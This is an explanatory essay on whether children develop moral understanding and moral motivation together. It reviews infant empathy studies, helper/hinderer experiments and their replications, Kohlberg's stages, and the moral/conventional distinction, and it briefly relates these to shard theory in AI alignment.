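# Do Children Acquire Moral Concepts and Moral Motivation Together? The Developmental Evidence and Its Bearing on Trained Networks

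## What it would mean for moral concepts and moral motivation to develop together

Moral development is the process by which children come to tell right from wrong and to act on the difference. A four-year-old can be much better at the first than the second. When asked, he says it is wrong to take a toy out of another child's hands, but a few minutes later he does it because he wants the toy.

A boy who says that taking another child's toy is wrong, and then takes it, may only be repeating what his mother says, without understanding what makes it wrong. He may understand and care a little, but want the toy more, or he may understand and not care at all. His behavior looks the same in all three cases. Developmental psychologists have long argued over which description fits most children. The underlying question is whether a child who learns what is wrong thereby comes to care about it, or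 whether understanding and caring develop separately.

The boy is not unusual. In *The Homogeneity and Heterogeneity of Moral Functioning in Preschool*, Tan, Mikami and colleagues gave 171 children aged three to six a series of action and judgment tasks. In the action tasks, children had the chance to pick up spilled blocks for the experimenter, comfort someone in distress or share stickers. In the judgment tasks, they judged puppets and characters in stories. Children who did well on one action task tended to do well on others, and the same was true of the judgment tasks, but the researchers found few links between the two sets. However, we can't tell from a weak correlation whether a child doesn't care or cares a little and gives in. We need to define moral concepts and moral motivation more precisely to make that distinction.

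### The terms

A *moral concept* is an idea such as wrong, fair or harm that a child can apply to new cases and tell apart from mere rules. Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality*, define morality as norms about other people's welfare, rights, fairness and justice. Researchers usually test for a moral concept by asking children whether an authority can change a rule. Most children say that hitting would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it, but accept that she can relax the dress code. Psychologists call this the moral/conventional distinction, and Dahl and Killen place the first categorical judgments of right and wrong at three to four years. Some researchers would rather leave morality undefined and ask people what the word means to them. But if two researchers then disagree about whether one-year-olds are "moral", it may be unclear whether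 they disagree about children or only about the word.

A *moral judgment* is a verdict that an act is right or wrong. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian (2020), in *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood*, point out that "What should he do?" and "Is it wrong?" are different questions. A child can hear the first as a request for advice and recommend whatever would benefit the person most. A researcher who scores that answer as poor moral judgment is partly measuring motivation.

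*Moral motivation* is what moves someone toward acting on a moral consideration, even when doing so means giving something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the ordinary adult pattern. A person who judges it right to keep a promise feels some pull to keep it. If she decides that a stranger's need matters more, the pull shifts to helping the stranger. On this description, the pull doesn't have to be strong enough to determine what she does. So the boy with the toy showed only that he had too little moral motivation on that occasion, not that he had none.

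Children's motives are also hard to infer from what they say. In *Why be moral?*, Sengsavang, Willemsen and Krettenauer (2015) argue that a child's explanation of why a rule holds is not valid evidence of why the child follows it. They asked 195 children aged 4 to 12 directly why they would want to help or share, and why they would not want to push or steal. The most common reason was the other person's needs and feelings, at 38% of all coded answers. But children gave self-interested reasons ("Because then they could hurt me") on about 1.4 of the five questions about avoiding harm, compared with 0.4 of the five about doing good. Two children may both refrain from stealing, one out of fairness and the other out of fear. And interviews can identify only the motives that children can put into words.

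*Empathic concern* is feeling for another person who is in distress. Psychologists distinguish it from personal distress, which is being upset oneself by someone else's crying. Sengsavang and colleagues note that personal distress can interfere with helping. Empathic concern doesn't require a moral concept, since a toddler can feel sorry for a crying playmate without thinking that anyone did wrong.

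*Prosocial behavior* is helping, comforting or sharing, whatever the motive. This definition leaves the motive open because helping, the easiest of these behaviors to observe in very young children, is also the easiest to over-interpret. In a common laboratory test, an adult drops a pen and reaches for it without success, and infants just over a year old often hand it back. Dahl and Killen attribute this to a wish to join in with what people are doing. Infants who help on one trial often don't on the next and go on playing, although helping would take almost no effort. Early in the second year they help more, and they also hit and kick more, sometimes for no visible reason. *Is young children's helping affected by helpees' need?* reports that preschoolers helped selectively when the other person was needy, while need made no difference to children of one and a half. This casts doubt on concern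 as the motive for the younger children's helping.

Not everyone reads infants this way. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that infants of 14 to 18 months help without being asked or offered anything in return, and they infer an intrinsic motive to help. *Happily Unhelpful* leaves open whether altruism or some other social motive explains the helping. But even if Warneken and Tomasello are right, an infant who likes to help may have no idea that helping is right. That infant would lack the moral concept, and therefore any specifically moral motive. Older children and adults, after all, condemn some helping, such as helping a friend to steal.

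*Conscience* is the inner system of guilt, rule-following and understanding that guides a child without supervision. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006), the source of this definition, describes guilt as the mechanism that makes misdeeds feel unpleasant. The term is useful, but it groups together things whose connection is in doubt, since a child could feel plenty of guilt without understanding much.

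### Three meanings of "together"

The claim that moral concepts and moral motivation develop together can mean three things. They may appear at about the same age (*same timing*), the same experiences may produce both (*shared source*), or they may stay together once formed. The opposite of the third is *separability*, which means that one can be weak, lost or changed while the other remains. It is easy to confuse these claims and to treat evidence for one as if it settled another.

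Appearing at the same age is weak evidence that two abilities share a source. Many children begin to walk and talk at about the same age, but learning to walk doesn't teach them to talk. Kochanska and Aksan observed reliable differences between children before the second birthday, both in distress after wrongdoing and in keeping to prohibitions. Yet they look for the temperamental root of guilt in fearfulness, and for that of rule-following in effortful control, the ability to deliberately hold back an impulse. Family life may contribute to both, so the sources may partly overlap. Neither guilt nor rule-following is a concept, but moral concepts and moral motivation could likewise appear at the same age and have different sources.

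Moral concepts and moral motivation can have the same source without developing at the same time. Suppose one child hits another and a parent reacts with strong feeling. According to *The emergence of human prosociality*, a child can use such a reaction to learn what the people around it treat as a norm. Once the child has internalized the norm, so that it follows it without outside pressure or reward, it may appraise its own misdeeds in the same way and feel guilty. *The expression of self-conscious emotions and their motivational and communicative function* describes guilt as an evaluation of one's own act that motivates repair. So the child could learn the norm from such scenes first and acquire the motive from them later. To make sense of the scenes, it would also draw on the empathic concern and readiness for norms that it already has.

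Moral judgment and motivation could develop together in childhood and still separate later. In a philosophers' thought experiment retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman judges that she ought to work to aid the sick and poor, and she does so for twenty years. Then she decides that she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to help, but the judgment no longer moves her. Conversely, sympathy and the concept of harm might have different origins but become so closely linked that an adult can't think of cruelty without recoiling.

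### The claim under test

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, are interested in moral development because human beings are the only known general intelligences that acquire human values. In 2022, two of these researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, proposed *shard theory*. They describe a person's values as "shards", context-dependent influences on decisions that are built up by reinforcement, in which a reward signal strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile, which rewards the thought that led to it, such as telling a joke, and makes the person more inclined to seek out the friend's company. The same experience presumably also teaches the person what the friend finds funny. Pope and Turner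 claim that reinforcement builds a person's values out of the same experiences that build their knowledge of the world. If this applies to morality, a person would learn what hurts others and come to care about not hurting them through the same experiences.

This claim requires moral concepts and moral motivation to have a shared source. They need not develop at the same time, because a child might learn a fact from one experience and need many more before it affects her decisions. They also need not remain linked, because later experience could weaken a value without erasing the knowledge. So the boy who takes the toy and the tired aid worker are not counterexamples. It would count against the claim if, for example, the experiences that improve some children's understanding of harm made no difference to how much they care about it.

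The claim is also too easy to satisfy if it means only that moral concepts and moral motivation both depend on social experience. Dahl and Killen remark that virtually any social interaction is relevant experience for morality, and that an infant without such experience would not develop at all. Grammar and table manners depend on social experience too. A more useful test is whether a difference in a particular experience, such as how a parent responds after a child has hurt someone, shows up in both the child's understanding and the child's concern.

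### Internalism and externalism

A dispute in philosophy could settle the question without any evidence from children. Motivational internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation to act on it, however weak, while externalists hold that a person can make such a judgment without any motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains both positions at length.

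Michael Smith's argument for internalism starts from changes of mind. Suppose a woman who protests outside an abortion clinic is persuaded, after a long argument, that abortion is permissible. People would expect her to stop protesting. Smith thinks the nature of moral judgment explains this, whereas an externalist has to add a standing desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He finds this an unattractive picture of a good person, who he thinks cares directly about fairness and about her friends. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replies for the externalists that a desire to be moral may first lead someone to want to help, and that the desire to help can later motivate her on its own. A child might come to care about others in this way. Externalists also need not treat the link between moral judgment and motivation as a coincidence. If sympathy runs deep in human nature, as David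 Hume believed, moral judgments will motivate most people even if the link is not a necessary one.

The difficulty comes with the *amoralist*, someone who seems to make moral judgments but is wholly unmoved by them. Internalists usually reply that such a person either lacks the concept or is insincere, like an unrepentant criminal who, hoping for a shorter sentence, tells the judge he knows his crime was wrong. By the same reasoning, a four-year-old who says that taking toys is wrong but feels no pull to leave them alone never really judged it wrong. If internalists say this of every child who appears to have the concept without the motive, then no study could show that moral judgment and moral motivation arrive separately, and the claim that they arrive together is not a discovery about children.

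Everyday speech also links moral belief to motivation. In one experiment, people heard about a marijuana smoker who calls smoking marijuana morally wrong but feels no guilt about it and doesn't mind others doing it. Most of them concluded that he doesn't really think it is wrong. Psychologists make a weaker form of the same link. Sengsavang and colleagues describe social domain theory, the school that studies the moral/conventional distinction, as internalist about children's motivation, since its proponents think children follow moral rules because doing so is right.

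Many internalists have since weakened the thesis. Smith limits it to people who are practically rational, and others limit it to people who are psychologically normal. Four-year-olds fall well short of practical rationality, so the boy with the toy is not a counterexample to Smith's version, but that version also implies very little about him. Adina Roskies objects that if "practically rational" just means wanting to act as one judges best, the thesis is true by definition and uninteresting. Jesse Prinz prefers to treat internalism as a psychological claim, which evidence can support or undermine. Even then, it matters whether apparent counterexamples, such as psychopaths, have moral concepts.

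It is simpler to define a moral concept by what a child can do with it, such as applying it to a new case or standing by a moral judgment when a teacher says otherwise, and to leave motivation out of the definition. Whether motivation develops along with the concept is then an empirical question. An internalist can still say that an unmoved child lacks a full moral concept, but the child's answers and behavior are the same under either description.

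### The kinds of evidence

Most studies measure either the concept or the motive well but leave the other to be inferred, and only some provide evidence about where either came from.

| Kind of evidence | What it measures | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Observation of infants | Helping, comforting, and preferences between helpful and unhelpful puppets | Whether the infant judges anything to be wrong |
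| Interviews about right and wrong | Moral judgments, and whether the child separates harm from breaches of convention | Whether the child would act on the judgment |
| Interviews about how wrongdoers feel | The emotion a child expects after a wrong act | What the child would feel or do in the same position |
| Sharing experiments | What a child gives up when giving has a real cost | Whether fairness, sympathy or a wish to look good was the reason |
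| Long-term family and twin studies | Which experiences and inherited differences go with later guilt, rule-following and concern | With certainty, which particular experience was the cause |
| Atypical development | Whether concept or motive can be weak or lost while the other remains | How the two arise in typical children |
| Computer models and trained networks | Whether a given way of learning could produce both | Whether children learn in that way |

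## Observation of infants: concern and helping before moral judgment

Six-month-olds are too young to be asked whether hitting is wrong, so researchers stage a small accident, have an adult cry over a banged knee for a minute, and film the infant's face. This lets them look for caring, or something close to it, long before they can detect moral concepts through interviews. If infants care about others before they can judge anything wrong, caring and moral judgment don't start together.

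### Hoffman's stages of empathy

Martin Hoffman's account of early empathy was dominant for decades. Hoffman thought that infants share other people's feelings well before they feel concern for them. Newborns cry when they hear another newborn cry, and they cry more at that sound than at other unpleasant noises of the same loudness. Hoffman took this to be emotional contagion. He thought that infants in their first year can't tell another's distress from their own, so when another child gets hurt, they become upset and seek comfort for themselves.

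Early in the second year, toddlers who see another child upset understand that the distress is the other child's, but they assume that the child will be comforted by the same things they are. In one of Hoffman's examples, a boy of about 14 months led a crying friend to his own mother, although the friend's mother was there. Later, children begin to offer what the other person needs. Later still, they can feel for someone whose life is hard even when that person isn't crying in front of them.

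In Hoffman's theory, growing understanding drives these changes. Real concern has to wait for an explicit sense of self, which psychologists test by putting a red spot on a child's nose and standing the child before a mirror. A child who touches its own nose has recognized itself, and children typically begin to do so toward the middle of the second year. So Hoffman does tie a motive to a piece of knowledge. But the knowledge is only that other people are separate beings, and a toddler can know that without having any idea of wrong. (Moral rules enter Hoffman's account later, largely through parental discipline.)

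The theory predicts that infants under a year old will react to someone else's pain with distress of their own and show no concern.

### Concern at three months, or in the second year?

Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2021, *Caring babies*) tested that prediction by visiting 165 infants from the Jerusalem area at home when they were 3, 6, 12 and 18 months old. The mother pretended to hurt her finger with a pounding toy, an experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, and a tablet played a video of a crying baby. For comparison, the mother read aloud from a school science textbook and the tablet showed a baby babbling. Coders rated the infant's concern from 0 to 3, based on its face, voice and posture while it looked at the victim.

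At 3 months, the infants' concern averaged 0.64 in the painful scenes and 0.25 in the neutral ones. At 6 months, the averages were 1.02 and 0.27. The infants' own distress was low, and no higher in the painful scenes than in the neutral ones, the reverse of what Hoffman's theory predicts. After 6 months, concern grew slowly, to 1.10 at 12 months and 1.29 at 18 months.

Helping appeared later. No infant tried to help or comfort anyone at 3 or 6 months, but 14% did at 12 months and 41% did at 18 months, by hugging the victim, offering a toy or trying to fetch another adult. Davidov and colleagues conclude that infants care about others well before they know what to do about it.

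A score of 1 on this scale means only a slight change of expression, such as a furrowed brow or a face that turns serious, and about four in ten of the 3-month-olds averaged 0.5 or less. To check that coders weren't simply seeing what they expected, the researchers had a coder rate silent footage of a sample of the 6-month-olds without knowing which scene was playing. The coder still gave much higher ratings for the painful scenes, so the infants did look different when someone was in pain.

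The early scores were also somewhat related to later behavior. An infant who scored a point higher on concern at 6 months had nearly three times the odds of trying to help at 18 months. The infant's own distress didn't predict later behavior. But the pattern is inconsistent, since the overall empathy score at 12 months didn't reliably predict helping at 18 months, even though it was measured much closer in time.

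Paulus, Becher and colleagues (2024), in *When do children begin to care for others?*, object that comparison scenes such as a mother reading a textbook aloud are dull, while a woman who suddenly starts wailing is startling. An infant might furrow its brow at anything sudden and emotional. They followed 127 infants in Munich from 6 to 18 months and added a scene in which the experimenter pretended to read a funny book and laughed for a minute. This let them test whether infants looked as "concerned" at laughter as at crying, which would mean the expression wasn't concern.

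At 6 months the infants averaged 0.32 when the experimenter cried and 0.15 when she laughed. The difference was statistically significant, but Paulus and colleagues discount it because it was less than half a point at the bottom of the scale. The difference hardly changed by 10 months. It then grew, and by 18 months the estimated scores were about 1.2 for crying and less than 0.1 for laughter. Paulus and colleagues conclude that true concern emerges in the second year, as Hoffman thought, though gradually rather than suddenly.

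The scene with the laughing adult helps rule out the explanation that infants only reacted to surprise. If they had, they should have reacted to both scenes alike, and even at 6 months they didn't quite do so. The scene does little to rule out that infants merely catch other people's moods, because an infant who only did that would look sad at crying and happy at laughter without caring about anyone.

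Another result from Munich bears on contagion. At 6 months, infants who scored higher on concern also tended to show more distress of their own, with a correlation of .42 when the experimenter cried and .26 when the mother did, but the link was gone at later ages. This suggests that in young infants the concern scale partly measures their own distress. Davidov and colleagues, however, found that concern and distress were either unrelated or negatively related.

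The studies also differ on whether concern is a general disposition. In Jerusalem, infants who showed more concern in one scene tended to show more in the others from 3 months on. In Munich, concern for the mother and concern for the experimenter were correlated only at 18 months. But the Munich team saw only about 60 infants at each of the two middle visits, so it could easily have missed a modest correlation at those ages.

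The two studies also found different levels of concern at 6 months, which the choice of control can't explain. Both teams had a female experimenter pretend to be in pain for a minute and scored infants' concern on versions of the same 0-to-3 scale. At 6 months the average scores were 1.13 in Jerusalem and 0.32 in Munich, but by 18 months they were close, at 1.33 and about 1.2. Davidov and colleagues, in Jerusalem, gave half a point even for a very fleeting expression, while the Munich coders used four levels, so some brief frowns may have counted only in Jerusalem. Paulus and colleagues, in Munich, also scored concern as zero whenever it coincided with the infant's own crying. It is unclear whether these rules explain the whole gap, but the age at which concern is said to begin depends heavily on how coders treat the faintest expressions.

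The Munich study gave less support to Hoffman's proposed mechanism than to his timetable. At 18 months, 45% of the 73 children who took the mirror test recognized themselves. Self-recognition was not reliably related to concern for the experimenter. It was weakly related to concern for the mother, but this was significant only on a one-sided test, meaning a test for an effect in the predicted direction only.

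### Infants in Uganda and the UK

Most of this research comes from cities in rich countries. *Early empathy development* (Vreden, Buryn-Weitzel and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 infants from farming villages in Uganda with 49 from in and around York, at 9 and 18 months. In one scene, an adult pretended to hit a finger with a toy hammer and acted hurt. In the control scene, the adult had the same accident but gave only a mild "Ooh!" and then stayed neutral and unresponsive. This control helps separate infants' reactions to pain from their reactions to an accident or to an adult who has stopped paying attention. Like the textbook control in the Jerusalem study, it doesn't show how infants would react to some other strong emotion.

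At 9 months, 37% of the Ugandan infants and 25% of the British infants looked concerned when their mother seemed hurt. Only three infants across both groups did so in the control scene. The expressions were brief, averaging 4 to 6% of the trial, and that share did not reliably increase by 18 months. But the proportion of infants who comforted their mother rose between 9 and 18 months, from 16% to 37% in Uganda and from 9% to 25% in the UK.

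So concern changed little while comforting grew, much as in Jerusalem. But concern at 9 months didn't predict comforting at 18 months. Vreden and colleagues suggest that their method may be partly responsible, because they measured how long an expression lasted but not how intense it was. They chose this measure to avoid giving lower scores to infants from a place where people show emotion less openly. Still, the evidence that early concern leads to later helping is now mixed.

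Infants in both countries comforted their mothers more than the experimenter, though they looked equally concerned about both. Davidov and colleagues found the same difference. They point out that toddlers may be shy about approaching a stranger, and that toddlers have practiced comforting their mothers, who have probably responded with smiles, praise and affection. If so, reward may partly explain the rapid growth of comforting in the second year.

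### Toddlers who help, and what rewards do to them

Warneken and Tomasello's case for an intrinsic motive to help rests partly on *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees* (2006), in which they presented 24 children aged 18 months with ten situations where an adult had a problem. In one, he dropped a marker and couldn't reach it; in another, he walked up to a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. In the control version of the marker task, he threw the marker down on purpose. In six of the ten situations, the children helped more when the adult needed help than in the control version, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once. They usually helped within ten seconds, before the adult had looked at them or mentioned the problem.

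The control shows that the children had worked out what the man was trying to do and weren't just fetching things. In a follow-up, 14-month-olds handed over objects that were out of reach but seldom managed the harder problems, presumably because the adult's goal was less clear. Understanding and motive do appear together in this kind of helping, but what the child understands is someone's goal, which is not a moral concept.

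In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello investigated children's motive for helping. Each time they helped an adult, some children received a small cube that operated an attractive toy, some received praise, and others received nothing. The rewards then stopped, but the adult continued to need help. Children who had received cubes now helped less than the others, while praise did not reduce helping. The researchers argue that the material reward had weakened the children's intrinsic motive to help.

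Psychologists already knew this effect from older children and called it overjustification. In the classic experiment, preschoolers who enjoyed drawing drew less in their free time after adults had promised and given them a certificate for it. This precedent supports Warneken and Tomasello on one point, since it suggests that the toddlers had liked helping for its own sake. But it also shows that rewards can reduce interest in an activity that isn't a kindness to anyone. A toddler who helps because joining in is fun, the motive Dahl and Killen favor, should therefore also help less once the rewards stop. Disappointment could also explain the drop in helping, because only the children with cubes had something attractive to lose.

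A later study gives somewhat better evidence that toddlers care about the outcome. Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello (2012) measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult needed something. The children's arousal fell when they helped, and it fell about as much when someone else helped instead. A child who only wanted to join in or earn a smile should have stayed aroused when someone else helped. These children were older, however, and preschoolers take account of need in a way that 18-month-olds don't seem to. Perhaps the motive changes between those ages while the behavior looks much the same.

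The reward experiment is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the claim that reinforcement builds values. If a reward strengthened whatever came before it, the cubes should have made the children keener to help. In shard theory, values depend on context, so the cubes may have strengthened a tendency to help when cubes are present, which nothing triggers once they are gone. This explanation fits the result, but it was not a prediction made in advance, and it doesn't explain why these children ended up less helpful than children who had received nothing.

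### The helper and the hinderer

Concern and helping are reactions to someone in trouble. In *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom tested whether infants also evaluate people by how they treat third parties. Such evaluation would bring infants closer to moral judgment. Infants of 6 and 10 months watched a wooden shape with large eyes struggle up a hill. Another shape pushed it up, and a third pushed it back down. An experimenter then held out the helper and the hinderer to see which one the infant reached for.

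All 12 of the 6-month-olds and 14 of the 16 10-month-olds chose the helper. When the object on the hill had no eyes and didn't move by itself, other infants showed no preference between the shape that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom concluded that infants evaluate others by their social behavior before they can talk, and proposed that this ability may be a foundation of moral thought.

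Attempts to repeat the study gave mixed results. In 2012 Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced up and down at the top of the hill after being helped. When they moved the bouncing to the hindering scene, infants preferred the hinderer. Hamlin replied that in Scarf's version the climber's eyes didn't point up the hill, so infants may not have understood what it was trying to do. A meta-analysis of published and unpublished studies by Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian (2018) found that about two thirds of young children chose the kinder character. This is a real preference, but far weaker than in the original study, where 26 of 28 infants chose the helper.

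ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run a shared protocol, then repeated the hill experiment, with Hamlin taking part. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report that 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old, of whom 567 remained in the analysis after exclusions. In the social version, 49.34% chose the helper. In the nonsocial version, where the characters pushed an object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance, and the two did not differ reliably from each other.

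Lucca and colleagues treat this as evidence against a preference for helpers in the hill scene. They say that the effect is weaker than earlier estimates, is absent, or appears later in development. That is a cautious reading of the result. A sample this large can't rule out a preference a few points above chance, but it does rule out anything close to the two thirds found in the meta-analysis, let alone the near-unanimous preference reported in 2007.

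Defenders of the original idea can reply that the ManyBabies infants watched the scenes on video, which may mean less to a baby than the live puppets Hamlin's infants saw. The laboratories also excluded nearly half of their infants. Infants might still prefer the kinder character in other scenes from this literature, such as one in which a puppet helps another to open a box. Reaching may also be a poor guide to what an infant has noticed. These explanations are all possible, but the hill scene was the founding demonstration, and anyone who now wants to claim that infants evaluate helpers and hinderers needs a large replication of one of the other scenes.

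### Why a preference is not a judgment

Even if such a replication succeeds, Dahl and Killen would still deny that infants make moral judgments. Someone can prefer apples to pears without condemning pears, and an infant who reaches for the helper may have decided only which of the two it would rather be near. To judge that pushing the climber down is *wrong* is to hold that nobody should do it, including the infant itself, and neither reaching for a toy nor handing back a marker can express that.

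Dahl and Killen date children's first moral judgments to age three or four. Davidov and colleagues put the start of concern for others at 3 months, and Paulus and colleagues put it between 14 and 18 months. By either estimate, children feel concern at least a year and a half before they are known to judge anything wrong. If "moral motivation" means concern of this kind, children do not acquire moral concepts and moral motivation at the same time.

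Infant concern is at most an ingredient of moral motivation, which requires a moral concept. Someone who thinks children acquire moral concepts and moral motivation together could still hold that concern becomes *moral* concern as soon as the child acquires the concept. The gap between concern and moral judgment may also be shorter than it appears. The evidence that moral judgment begins at three or four comes largely from interviews, which require language, and a two-year-old may have some grasp of wrong but be unable to show it.

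The disagreement between the Jerusalem and Munich studies matters more for the question of a shared source. An infant who cares at 3 months has hardly had time to learn to care from the kind of experience that could also teach it what is wrong. If concern doesn't develop until 14 or 18 months, more than a year of family life comes first and may help to form it. Paulus and colleagues looked for such an influence and found that infants whose mothers responded more sensitively at 6 months grew faster in concern for the experimenter between 10 and 14 months. But sensitivity on its own had no reliable effect on growth in the other two periods, or on concern for the mother in any period. Between 14 and 18 months, among infants who were easily upset, those with more sensitive mothers gained less concern.

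## Interviews about right and wrong: when moral concepts appear and whether they predict conduct

Once children can talk, researchers can ask them what is wrong and why, but the age at which children seem to have moral concepts depends heavily on the question. Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg asked children to explain their answers to hard cases, and concluded that they see morality mostly as obedience or self-interest until around age ten or later. Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana asked simpler questions about easy cases and found moral concepts in three-year-olds. If Kohlberg was right, children feel concern for others many years before they understand morality, but the gap may be less than two years if Turiel and Smetana were right.

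### Piaget's broken cups

Piaget, a Swiss psychologist, told children pairs of stories and asked which child had done worse. In one pair, a boy breaks 15 cups while trying to help his mother, and another breaks one cup while trying to steal cookies. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) reports that children under 10 or 11 tend to say the first boy did worse, because he did more damage, while older children blame the boy who was trying to steal. At about the same age, children stop thinking of rules as fixed commands from adults or God and begin to see them as agreements that people can change.

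Researchers still use such pairs of stories. In *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment*, Margherita cuts a small hole in her dress while playing with scissors when her mother is out, and Lucia cuts a big hole in hers while making her mother a present. The child being interviewed says who was naughtier and why, and a coder notes whether the child mentions the intention, the damage or the broken rule.

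A weakness of these stories is that the better intention always comes with the greater damage, so a child who understands both has to decide which matters more. When later researchers kept the damage equal, much younger children took intentions into account.

### Kohlberg's dilemma and the six stages

Kohlberg, an American psychologist, extended Piaget's method to adolescents. For his 1958 dissertation he interviewed 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, and a druggist is charging $2,000 for the one drug that might save her, ten times what it cost him to make. Heinz can raise only half. The druggist won't lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done that.

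Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave for their answers, not whether they answered yes or no. He sorted these reasons into six stages, grouped in three levels. The interviewer asks for reasons and then changes the case to see whether they still hold. A version of the interview from Centropa, a Jewish historical institute, includes questions about whether Heinz should steal for a stranger or for a pet he loves, and whether breaking the law makes the theft morally wrong.

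| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A typical answer about Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | He shouldn't steal, because he'll go to jail |
| Preconventional | 2 | Serving one's own interests and making fair trades | He should steal, because his wife might return the favor |
| Conventional | 3 | Having good motives toward people one is close to | He should steal, because no husband should watch his wife die |
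| Conventional | 4 | Maintaining law and social order | He meant well, but there would be chaos if everyone did this |
| Postconventional | 5 | Upholding the rights and procedures of a good society | He should steal, because her right to live comes before property |
| Postconventional | 6 | Following principles that are fair from everyone's position | Even the druggist would put life first if he might be the one dying |

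People at different stages can reach the same verdict. A child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both condemn the theft because it is illegal, but the child can add only that thieves get punished, while the adult can explain what laws are for. Children at stage 1 can also approve of the theft, as one did who said that Heinz had asked first and hadn't stolen anything big, so he wouldn't be punished.

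Kohlberg claimed that everyone moves through the stages in order, though not everyone reaches the top. But in the first long-term studies, some teenagers seemed to skip a stage or slip back. He then revised the scoring, using seven boys from his original sample, and tested it on 51 others he had followed for 20 years. None of them skipped a stage, and about 6% showed signs of slipping back. Under the stricter scoring, stage 4 became the most common stage only when the men were in their twenties and thirties, and stage 5 remained rare. Kohlberg stopped scoring stage 6, partly because researchers weren't finding people who consistently reasoned at that stage.

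### Knowing the good and choosing it

Kohlberg endorsed Plato's claim that a person who knows the good chooses it. *Philosophical Moorings* (2021) classes both him and Piaget as moral cognitivists, who hold that anyone who knows the ideal form of justice chooses it. This view is close to internalism, since it implies that someone who fully understands why a life matters more than a druggist's profit doesn't need a separate desire to be good.

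Kohlberg knew that people who talk at a high moral level may still behave badly. According to Crain, he predicted that conduct becomes more consistent at higher stages because the standards are more stable. For example, people at stage 3 base decisions on other people's feelings, which vary from case to case, while people at stage 4 rely on fixed laws.

He also thought that children work out the stages for themselves, rather than absorbing them from adults, when other people challenge their opinions and they have to consider another point of view. His student Moshe Blatt tested this by leading sixth graders in 12 weekly debates about moral dilemmas and encouraging arguments one stage above those most of the class used. More than half the students moved up a full stage. When Blatt and others repeated the experiment, the gains were usually a third of a stage or less, though still larger than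 in control groups.

Experiments like Blatt's could test whether moral concepts and moral motivation have a shared source, because the researcher changes one kind of experience and looks for the effect. But Blatt's result concerns only reasoning. To support a shared source, the debates would also have to make students care more about the people in the dilemmas, or treat their classmates better.

The interview also mixes moral concepts with motives. One boy thought that whether Heinz should steal the drug depended on what Heinz wanted. Heinz could steal it to keep his wife, or leave it if he preferred to find a younger and prettier one. Kohlberg scored this answer as stage 2. But the boy may have understood that letting a wife die is wrong and taken "should" as a request for advice, the confusion that Nunner-Winkler and Sodian warn about. If the stages partly measure what a child cares about,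 any link between stage and conduct is partly a link between motive and conduct.

### Hitting, pajamas and the teacher's permission

Turiel and Smetana used everyday misdeeds rather than hard dilemmas. In their method, an interviewer tells a preschooler two stories, one in which a child hits another and one in which a child comes to school in pajamas or calls the teacher by her first name. The interviewer asks whether each act was all right and how bad it was. To find out whether the child distinguishes moral wrongs from mere rule violations, the interviewer then asks whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it, if there were no rule against it, or if it happened in another school.

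*How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* refers to more than 100 studies of this kind. Even three-year-olds say hitting is wrong no matter who allows it, at home as well as at school. When asked why, they say it hurts or is unfair. But they accept that a teacher or another school can change the rule about first names. According to *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*, preschoolers also judge moral violations more serious than conventional ones and more deserving of punishment.

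Smetana and Judith Braeges (1990) found no sign of the distinction in children shortly after their second birthday. It began to appear just before the third and was firmer at three and a half.

From about three, children also protest unprompted when someone harms another person, even if they have nothing at stake. This makes it less likely that they are only telling the interviewer what adults want to hear. But they protest in the same way when someone breaks the rules of a simple game, so a protest alone doesn't show that a child distinguishes morality from convention.

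Children's answers may also reflect strong feelings more than an understanding of harm. The philosopher Shaun Nichols found that people tend to treat disgusting breaches of manners, such as spitting in one's own water glass before drinking from it, as wrong even if the host allows them. These answers resemble those about hitting, even though nobody is hurt. If preschoolers' answers about hitting similarly depend on feeling sorry for the victim, the moral concept would draw on empathic concern from the start. Children's explanations, such as "because it hurts", fit this account but also fit a less emotional understanding of harm.

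### Why the two methods give such different ages

Heinz's dilemma sets a life against property and the law. A child who knows that stealing is wrong, and that letting someone die is wrong, still has to decide which is worse. Hitting has no comparable justification. Kohlberg also scored the quality of children's explanations, and children can often recognize a difference well before they can explain it. Turiel and Smetana look mainly at the pattern of answers to simple questions.

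Two methods of assessing moral understanding can give different results for the same person. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* describes a patient, B.W., who was born with damage to a region at the front of the brain. In Kohlberg's interview he reasoned at the preconventional level, mostly about avoiding trouble for himself. Yet he correctly ranked moral violations as worse than conventional ones, and gave pain as the reason not to punch someone.

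Kohlberg probably also underestimated how often young children think about others. In interviews by Sengsavang and colleagues, children mentioned the other person's needs and feelings more often than any other kind of reason. Kohlberg would have expected such reasons mainly from teenagers.

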